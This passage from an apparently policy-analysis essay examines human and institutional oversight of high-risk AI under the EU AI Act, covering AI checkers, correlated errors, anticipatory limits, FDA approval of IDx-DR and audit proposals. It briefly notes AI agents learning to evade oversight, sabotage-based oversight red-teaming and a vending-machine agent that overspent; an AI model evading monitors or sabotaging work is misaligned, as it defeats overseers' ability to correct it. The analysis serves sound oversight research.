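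The argument for letting a checker accept or reject outputs by itself starts with paragraph 3, which lets a provider ensure oversight through built-in measures, measures for the deployer, or both. A provider could argue that an automatic checker is one of these built-in measures and that nothing more is necessary. According to the In Principle article's summary, Recital 73 also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. If a system acts in milliseconds, any check before the action has to be automatic.

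If one AI system checked another, a person would still supervise the checker. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, distinguishes human participation in every decision, which it considers often impossible or undesirable, from "human command", in which people monitor a system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. A manager who sets the checker's thresholds, reads its logs and can switch everything off has something like human command.

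But paragraph 4 begins by stating that it implements paragraphs 1, 2 and 3, so built-in measures must leave people with the five abilities it lists, including the ability to override in a particular case. Paragraph 1 also requires that people be able to oversee the high-risk system itself, and someone who only watches the checker may know almost nothing about that system. If an AI system could be the overseer, the words "natural persons" would have no effect, and a provider could comply by selling a second model to oversee the first, with no human involved. AESIA likewise thinks that the transfer of control to an AI system "cannot be total" and that a human must be present at some point in the process.

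Practitioners disagreed about this in a June 2026 discussion on a Commission website, which began with Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026). Remy Wehrung argued that organisations will not rely on employees to supervise and document every AI-assisted decision. He expects AI monitors to record the context of decisions and test whether people could still intervene, and he thinks Article 14 may not require a human to perform every oversight activity. Mototsugu Shiraki replied that a monitor can verify that someone carried out an oversight step but cannot supply that person's reasons if they were never recorded. These forum posts have no legal authority, but they help distinguish protecting the conditions for human oversight from replacing the human. Wehrung's monitors mostly do the first, which is easier to reconcile with Article 14.

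The arguments against relying on an AI checker are stronger if it is the only oversight than if a person can review any case. It also matters which decisions the checker can make alone. A checker that can only hold readings back for a clinician causes delay when it is wrong, but one that can release readings that would otherwise have waited for the clinician lets its errors reach patients. California's rule on health insurance already makes this kind of distinction, since it reserves refusals for a licensed professional but does not restrict approvals. Article 14 does not make this distinction, but a regulator could base it on the requirement that oversight measures fit the risk.

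### One system or two

Whether the checker needs an overseer of its own depends partly on whether it counts as a separate system. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. According to Arthur Cox's summary, the draft treats several AI systems within a more complex system as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. It also treats AI agents as one system if they coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop companies from escaping the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

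A checker that selects readings or recommends verdicts clearly influences decisions about patients, so a provider that sells it with the scan-reading program is probably selling one system. A tool that only records how long the clinician spent on each scan is probably not part of that system. Explanations are harder to classify, because a good one may change the clinician's mind.

If the program and the checker are one system, one oversight arrangement covers both, and the hospital does not need a second overseer. Clause (a) requires that the clinician be able to understand the checker's limitations, and clause (b) covers her tendency to over-rely on it. If they are two systems and the checker is not itself high-risk, Article 14 does not apply to the checker. Clause (b) concerns only the output of "a high-risk AI system", so the provider would have no duty to make her aware that she may trust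 the checker too much. The single-system reading is therefore better for patients, and simpler.

The Commission's draft is not binding and addresses only whether a system is high-risk. Enzai, an AI governance company, infers from it that the obligations attach to the whole collection of agents. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer, Horion, who says that classification must reflect how the components actually work together. This supports Enzai's inference but does not settle what Article 14 requires of each component.

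Some checkers may also fall under the Act's exemption for certain Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions. According to Freshfields, the nature and degree of human involvement may support an argument that a system does only limited or preparatory work. A benefits office might make this argument for a tool that sorts case files before a caseworker reads all of them, but the argument fails if she reads only the files the tool selects.

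The hospital may take on more obligations if it adds the checker itself. Under Article 25 of the Act, which the draft guidelines restate, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that tells a general-purpose chatbot to check scan readings could be changing its purpose in this way. The chatbot's provider may have obligations too, because the Commission treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

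This gives hospitals a bad incentive to leave a clinician alone with the program, because giving her a second opinion may turn the hospital from a deployer into a provider, with far more duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could remove much of the problem by explaining when a deployer may add a safety check without becoming a provider.

### Where the regress could stop

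Treating the program and the checker as one system answers the legal question of who needs an overseer, but the clinician may still be unable to judge that system. She needs help because the program reads scans better than she does, and if the checker does too, she can't judge it either. Adding more checkers raises the same difficulty. If the law accepted an AI overseer at every level, each overseer would need another, without end. Requiring a person at some level would end the series, but that person may be unable to judge what reaches her.

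The chain of oversight can end with a person who is less capable than the systems she oversees, if the last link gives her something she can test. For example, a checker might flag a dose because the patient's kidney function was 28 on Tuesday, below the minimum for that drug. A nurse can confirm both facts in the patient's record and the drug's instructions. She doesn't have to trust the checker, even though she couldn't have picked this dose out of 5,000 herself.

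The chain of overseers can also end at software that isn't AI. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to generate outputs, and under the Commission's draft, not every software application qualifies. A rule that blocks any dose above 200 milligrams doesn't infer anything, so Article 14 doesn't require an overseer for it. A person still has to choose the limit and remains responsible for it.

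If neither is possible, the hospital may still learn how often the checker is wrong by testing it on old cases with known outcomes. The clinician then judges the checker's record instead of each output. She can rely on a checker that missed 10 of 100 known faults without understanding how it finds them, just as she relies on a blood test. But results from past cases are weak evidence of how well the checker will catch new kinds of failure. AESIA's guide supports stricter requirements here, since it says that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding verification and governance must be.

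An arrangement for overseeing AI that works at one site may fail at another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, though this may be due to the better models as much as to the second agent. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, however, the same setup lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. One small experiment proves little, but an authority that had approved the arrangement based on the first site would have been wrong about the second.

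A chain of AI systems can also fail if the system at the bottom learns to evade the ones above it. Nannini and colleagues list oversight evasion among the problems specific to agents and trace the risk to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For the related problem of security, they propose enforcing an agent's permissions outside the language model. A model with no password for the payroll database can't get in by persuading a checker. This works like the dose limit, and it fits the recital's call for constraints that a system cannot override.

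If a hospital has none of these stops, the person at the end of the chain can only agree. Her presence may satisfy the words "natural persons", but it is hard to see how she could oversee the system effectively.

### Limits that people set before an agent acts

Anticipatory oversight, a proposal Baum and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids some of this by moving the person's judgment to a point where she can still exercise it. They build on Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns. The more automated the process, the less she can usefully monitor while it runs, so most of her effective work then falls before it starts and after it ends.

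This is why they have her set rules and escalation conditions before the agent runs and review the logs afterward. During the run, the agent acts alone unless it meets one of those conditions, such as a certain level of uncertainty.

She has to write these things down because the usual ways of delegating don't work reliably with an AI agent. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why a matter is important, and correct him if he doesn't. Employees also learn much of what an organisation cares about without being told. An AI agent lacks that background, and talking with it may not change how it behaves. Baum and colleagues warn that an agent can respond well to narrow, immediate reasons while losing sight of the plan they serve. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but treats the trip as a race when the driver wanted to get home safely.

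An agent that screens job applications, which Nannini and colleagues classify as high-risk, illustrates the method's strengths and limits. Each rejection of an applicant with a gap in her career may look reasonable. After 300 such rejections, inspecting the log reveals that the agent has been screening out parents, but those applicants have already been rejected. A rule that the agent may rank applicants but never reject one would have protected those applicants, provided that the recruiter thought of the rule beforehand and read to the bottom of the ranking.

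Baum and colleagues argue that this is still oversight in the sense of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires oversight while a system is in use, and the limits are set before the agent acts. But a company uses an agent for months, over many runs, so a recruiter who sets rules on Monday, reads logs on Friday and changes the rules the following week is overseeing it while it is in use. The clauses on overriding and stopping the system are a bigger obstacle to any version in which she can't step in during a run. Baum and colleagues present their method as an extension of intervention during use, so she keeps that power and their proposal probably satisfies Article 14.

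Rules for the AI system don't entirely remove the need for a checker. Ordinary software can enforce "never reject an applicant", but a rule such as "treat career gaps fairly" needs interpretation every time. If another AI model interprets it for hundreds of applications an hour, the company again relies on a checker that decides alone.

Legal scholars disagree about how well the Act deals with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* finds its oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people, and notes that Article 14 doesn't apply to many agents because they are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework addresses the risks in principle but that providers lack guidance on applying it. Article 14's flexible wording supports their view when oversight consists of limits and escalation rules. *Regulating AI Agents* is more convincing on agents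 whose behaviour changes after approval, because a person who set limits for last month's agent may not know how this month's version will behave under them.

### Guidance and standards up to December 2026

Providers have little official guidance on which of these arrangements will comply. The Commission has announced guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which should cover Article 14, but the draft of May 2026 deals only with classification. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version of that draft by the end of 2026. The guidelines the Commission published on 12 November concern the transparency duties in Article 50, such as labels for deep fakes (Jones Walker, *Label Me This*, 2026). It appears not to have published any on Article 14 by early December.

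The most relevant document is a draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, which deals only with human oversight. According to the German standards institute's web page *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), the draft was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. European standards bodies had earlier planned a single standard for oversight, logging and transparency.

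The draft's table of contents, which DIN publishes, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The second category suggests that the drafters accept case selection, in which a person acts only when alerted. A separate clause covers situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Others cover tests for automation bias and tools that help people interpret outputs. A clause on biometric identification covers technical means to stop matches from going through without review.

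If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this effect for a related standard on quality management. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, also offers guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives February 2026 as the end of the draft's comment period. An international standard carries the same presumption only if the EU adopts and cites it.

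Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the European bodies aimed to finish their AI standards in the last quarter of 2026 and would publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new application dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

### Faults that the person and the checker both miss

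Every form of AI assistance relies on the hope that the checker will catch what the person misses. Suppose the clinician misses 20% of the program's faults and the checker misses 10%. Each examines the reading separately, and the hospital investigates if either raises an alarm, so a fault gets through only if both miss it.

Out of 1,000 faults, the checker misses 100, and everything depends on how many of those 100 the clinician catches.

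| How their errors relate | Faults the clinician catches among the checker's 100 | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 20 (2%) |
| Half of the checker's misses also fool her | 50 | 50 (5%) |
| All of the checker's misses also fool her | 0 | 100 (10%) |

If their errors are independent, the pair misses a tenth of what the clinician would miss alone. If the checker misses only cases that she also misses, the pair misses half of what she would miss alone, which is no better than the checker without her. Both error rates are the same in every row, so a provider that advertises 90% sensitivity for the checker and 80% for clinicians hasn't shown which row applies to the hospital.

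Adding a reviewer doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as an earlier one. If the first two reviewers' errors are independent, a third that also misses 10% of faults, independently of both, cuts the 20 remaining faults to 2. A copy of the first reviewer that makes the same mistakes leaves all 20.

Dependence can also come from the procedure. Suppose the checker and the clinician would otherwise make unrelated mistakes, but she sees "no fault found" before she looks at the scan, and relaxes. If she now misses 60% of the faults the checker missed, 60 get through instead of 20.

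Article 14's only requirement of independence is the word "separately" in the rule on facial recognition, which concerns two people. The draft standard likewise puts its clause on reviewer independence in the chapter on biometric identification. A law that relied on AI checkers would need to go further, starting with a limit on the faults that both reviewers miss. A modest, fairly inexpensive test will usually show whether the reviewers' errors coincide. On 100 known faults, two reviewers with independent errors should both miss about 2, while two whose errors coincide should both miss about 10.

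A rule that the checker must come from a different supplier would be easier to enforce, but it would not guarantee that the checker makes different mistakes. Two companies may have trained their models on the same public scans, labelled by the same radiologists. The clinician may also have learned from a textbook that both models were trained on. The rule is still worth having as a minimum, mainly because it excludes copies of the program, which would tend to approve its mistakes.

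Legislators could also require the clinician to record her view before she sees the checker's. This would keep her errors independent of the checker's, but there is evidence that clinicians gain more when they see the case and the AI output together. A second clinician could resolve disagreements between the clinician and the checker, though this would take more staff time. The extra time may not be justified for a program that reads ordinary scans, but it probably is for irreversible treatment.

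The test results also go out of date. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains unclear how often to re-evaluate oversight processes. For a pair of reviewers, the duty to test again should arise with each update to the checker rather than at a fixed interval, because a single update can change which faults the checker and the clinician both miss. The provider knows when an update happens. If the program and the checker are legally one system, clause (a) requires the provider to help overseers understand the system's limitations, which include the faults that both the checker and typical overseers miss.

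## Oversight by institutions instead of individual reviewers

A hospital that pairs a clinician with an AI checker has to test the pair again after every update, which a clinician can't do between patients. Institutional oversight gives such work to organisations that test, approve, audit and withdraw systems. A doctor using a program has to decide whether a particular dose is right, while an approving authority has to decide whether the program is wrong too often. The authority doesn't have to recognise a wrong dose in advance, provided that it eventually learns which patients the program harmed.

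*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three layers of oversight that can operate at the same time. In real time, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. At the systemic layer, a developer monitors many cases for declining accuracy and retrains the model. At the compliance layer, a hospital officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The paper accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, which would leave oversight to the other two layers.

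### Green's burden of proof

Green concludes that most existing oversight policies don't work and proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would write a report defending its choice, and the public or an elected body would then review the report and approve or reject the plan.

The report must first show that an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how accurate the software is. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests, relative to the stakes.

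| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Once a patient has chosen chemotherapy, calculating the dose needs little discretion, so a well-tested dosing program could set it. Green would allow a person to supervise such a program, but he warns that too much human involvement could make its decisions worse. Setting a prison sentence needs a lot of discretion, so a judge should do it, however trustworthy a sentencing program is.

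If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they can. Developers would start with quick experiments on laypeople to find out where people and the algorithm work poorly together, and then test the professionals who will use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that staff can oversee it as expected. It would also have to keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

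Green's example of public review is Cambridge, Massachusetts. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments that want surveillance technology to publish a report on it, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval.

This proposal suits systems that outperform their overseers, because it doesn't assume that a suitable overseer exists. If experiments showed that doctors made the dosing program's results worse, a public hospital could not cite their oversight as a safeguard. It would have to justify the program by the program's own record or not use it. Green's proposal would also stop managers who adopted a flawed system without evidence of how well people could oversee it from blaming staff for failing to do so.

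The weakness is that agencies duplicate each other's testing. If a hundred agencies buy the same program, each needs its own experiments, and few employ researchers who could run them. Some of the testing has to be local, since staff and working conditions differ, but one national authority could measure the program's accuracy for everyone.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, supports Green's demand for evidence but starts from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democratic government partly because distrust is built into it. Elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against officials who fail or abuse their position. Laux applies this idea, which he calls institutionalised distrust, to the people who oversee AI. These overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, like an auditor who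 wants the company to hire him again.

Laux proposes six principles. Organisations should justify their oversight with evidence, rotate auditors, have groups make decisions, limit the powers of each oversight body, let affected people appeal or sue, and publish how the oversight works, including any use of AI in it.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win one over, but each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. Groups can also make mistakes worse if their members copy one another. Laux thinks the two-person check on face matches needs a third person if it is meant to improve accuracy, because combining only two judgments almost never improves it.

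Laux judges that the principles reliably help with bad incentives, but that their effect on competence is uncertain and can be negative. If a doctor can't recognise a fatal dose, distrusting her more will not help, because motivation is not her problem. However, Laux notes that someone who audits a hospital's AI system may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. The auditor can therefore be competent at auditing even if the system is better than he is at medicine.

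### Approval on measured results

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first device on the market to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A doctor uploads photographs of the patient's retinas. If the images are good enough, the program gives one of two results: more than mild disease, with an instruction to refer the patient to a specialist, or negative, with advice to screen again in 12 months.

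The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes who had no history of diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that the researchers decided in advance that, to pass, the program had to find more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. They judged its results against those of a specialist reading centre, which used wider, three-dimensional photographs and a second type of retinal scan.

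Among the 819 participants with complete results, the program found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others (University of Iowa, 2018). The published rates are 87.2% and 90.7%, although the raw counts give 89.5% for the second. The program passed on both measures, but only narrowly on detection. The 95% confidence interval for detection runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below the 85% mark.

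Most primary care doctors could not read these images as well as a specialist, so asking them to approve each result would add little. The authorisation relies on measured accuracy instead, and the program can return only a few results, which limits the harm from mistakes. Of the 238 people the program flagged in the trial, 65 had at most mild disease and in a clinic would have seen a specialist unnecessarily. The 25 people it missed are more worrying, but the advice to return in a year gives the clinic another chance to find the disease.

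The FDA also reviewed material that a clinic would be unlikely to read. Its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* lists a hazard analysis and design specifications among the documents the company supplied. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, and calls the arrangement exceptional.

A European clinic that uses an AI program to read retinal images would probably still need a human overseer once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices. The overseer could be useful without reading the images, for example by referring anyone with worrying symptoms even if the program finds nothing wrong.

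The approval depended on judging the program against a reading centre that had better images and was more reliable. If a program outperformed every reading centre, the authority would have to wait and see which patients lost their sight to evaluate it.

### What a clean test record proves

If a program's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% cutoff, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with passing every test satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

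An authority that finds no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This means that a program with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass every test at most about 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the program's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The bound requires many cases when errors are rare. The hypothetical dosing program kills 5 patients in 100,000, and the hospital's best doctor kills 20. After 10,000 doses without a death, an authority could rule out only rates above 30 in 100,000, so it couldn't conclude that the program was safer than the doctor. It would need 15,000 doses without a death, and the program has only about a 47% chance of achieving that. If one patient died, the authority would need about 23,700 doses in total, with no second death, to draw the same conclusion.

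The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 60 of 3,000 test patients have kidney disease and the system makes no failures. This supports a failure rate below 0.1% for patients like the whole group, but only below about 5% for those with kidney disease. A hospital that treats mostly kidney patients should use the 5% figure. If the 3,000 tests are really 100 cases with small variations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound is closer to 3%.

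The capability gap matters again if the people marking the tests miss failures. If they notice only half, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no recorded failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, a clean record gives no information about how often it happens, however many tests they run.

A provider can also choose which results to submit. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a program, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and tests each one 3,000 times. There is about a 64% chance that at least one version will show no failures, and the provider can present that result as evidence of safety. Authorities can prevent this by running the tests themselves or, as in the eye trial, by having the pass marks and the version fixed beforehand.

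### Testing the overseers

An authority that relies on people to catch a program's errors needs to test both the people and the program. Companies can easily document that they appointed and trained an overseer, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* considers these procedures a poor proxy for the ability to override a system. It cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

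The paper seems too pessimistic about whether regulators can verify this ability, because they can measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests having overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct those outputs accurately. An experiment could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's output.

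Planting errors lets an institution measure how well a reviewer catches them when real errors are rare. Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong doses among 1,000, and a doctor reviewing them catches 40. Her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The hospital also has to count the correct doses she rejects, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

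People probably look harder when they know that 1 dose in 20 is wrong. A more realistic test would plant errors rarely and without warning in routine work, as airports do when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Unlike AESIA's exercises, which run only in test environments, such a test would need software that removes each planted dose before it could reach a patient. The planted errors might also help the doctor stay alert.

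Bodkin and colleagues describe oversight red-teaming, a related proposal for AI companies. A company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and checks whether its normal monitoring would detect the sabotage. Companies could also look back at real defects and record how much human review each one had received, but this method reveals a weakness only after it has done damage.

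All these tests require money and expertise. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that reliable conclusions often need several studies. It suggests starting with a checklist and running experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. But a company could pass a checklist without raising any doubts and still have a doctor who misses half the AI's errors, so it would be safer to require experiments wherever a missed error could kill someone.

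### Comprehension audits

Developers can stop understanding their own systems before any hospital buys them. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026. The auditors would check whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it, whereas most audits examine the product or the company's procedures.

The auditors pick one contribution, such as a change to how a company trains its models. The contribution may consist of hundreds of AI-written pieces of code. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

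At least one team member must give an adequate answer about each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process it followed, and good familiarity with the results. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for the result.

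The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 16%, so a company shouldn't treat three months without failures as proof that its staff understand their work.

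Nobody has tried the method at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. Auditors might also be lenient with a company that pays them. More fundamentally, the audits don't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field doesn't know. A team could get full marks without being able to say why its model recommended a particular dose. The audits would show only that people understand how they built and tested the model, which some AI companies currently can't be sure of.

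### Outside auditors inside the companies

Comprehension audits need auditors with deep access, and some of that access may become available. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in 2026 to engage independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic also wants governments to make this mandatory. Neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work.

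Giving outside evaluators access like an employee's would go well beyond current standards. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such evaluators, covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but not to the underlying code or the people who wrote it. ISO/IEC 42001, under which both companies are certified, deals with whether management processes exist. Evaluators would still depend on a promise, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

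A law could remove that dependence. Bodkin and colleagues write that rules, including some in New York and Illinois, are prompting AI companies to adopt more formal procedures. They consider mandatory outside audits a strong safeguard if the company can't choose its auditor. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, has proposed with a colleague that governments license private regulators and require each AI developer to have one verify its compliance.

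The EU's AI Act already uses outside checks for some high-risk systems. Depending on the system, the provider either assesses its own compliance or has it assessed by an independent organisation called a "notified body". Laux recommends rotating auditors because he worries that providers who can choose their auditor will favour a lenient one.

### Whether institutions have the same gap

The obvious objection to institutional oversight is that institutions consist of people. If no doctor can recognise the program's mistakes, it's hard to see how a committee of doctors could. The World Economic Forum article adds that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models, has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. The article attributes this to a difference in competence, not a conspiracy. Specialists in advanced AI mostly work for the companies that build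 it, or used to.

Auditors have a similar problem. Bodkin and colleagues describe a small, new market in which a few verification organisations depend on a few AI companies for work and access, so it is doubtful that they could freely report a failure. An institution's mistake also affects more people than an individual's. A doctor who wrongly trusts the dosing program endangers her own patients, but if the authority wrongly approves it, patients are at risk in every hospital that buys it.

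The best answer to doubts about the authority's competence is that it can measure how often the program fails without being able to spot each failure. It can combine doctors who know which patients are hard to treat, statisticians who can design a trial and engineers who can read the software's logs, none of whom has to be better than the program at setting doses. This works only where someone eventually learns whether the doses were right.

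Institutions also have more time and access than individual reviewers. A doctor may have a minute to approve a dose, while an authority can follow patients for a year and compare hospitals. The authority can also demand the provider's test history, including the versions that failed, when the doctor sees only the manual and the screen. Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, but rotation, published results and a ban on choosing one's own auditor would reduce them.

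An authority's power to refuse approval probably matters most. A doctor who is unsure about a dose the program recommends still has to treat the patient, and she has little reason to think her own dose would be better. An unsure authority can keep the program off the market until the provider supplies better evidence. The provider knows the most about the program and cannot sell it in the meantime, so it has a reason to share what it knows.

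But refusing approval can also lead to deaths, because doctors make more fatal dosing mistakes than the program does. If hospitals would otherwise use the program for 100,000 doses a year, each year of delay means 15 more deaths. An authority that insisted on certainty would do more harm than one that approved the program on reasonable evidence and kept checking. The authority could start by approving the program for a few hospitals, then extend approval as the record grows or withdraw it if deaths rise.

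No realistic amount of testing is enough for very rare disasters. To support a failure rate below 1 in a million, an authority would need about 3 million tests without a failure. At ten minutes per test, expert marking would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. The authority could share the marking among many experts or automate some of it, but if it automated any, it would have to test the automated marker too. Where that isn't feasible, it can still limit the harm a failure could cause, as the FDA did with a program that could only refer patients or have them screened again in a year.
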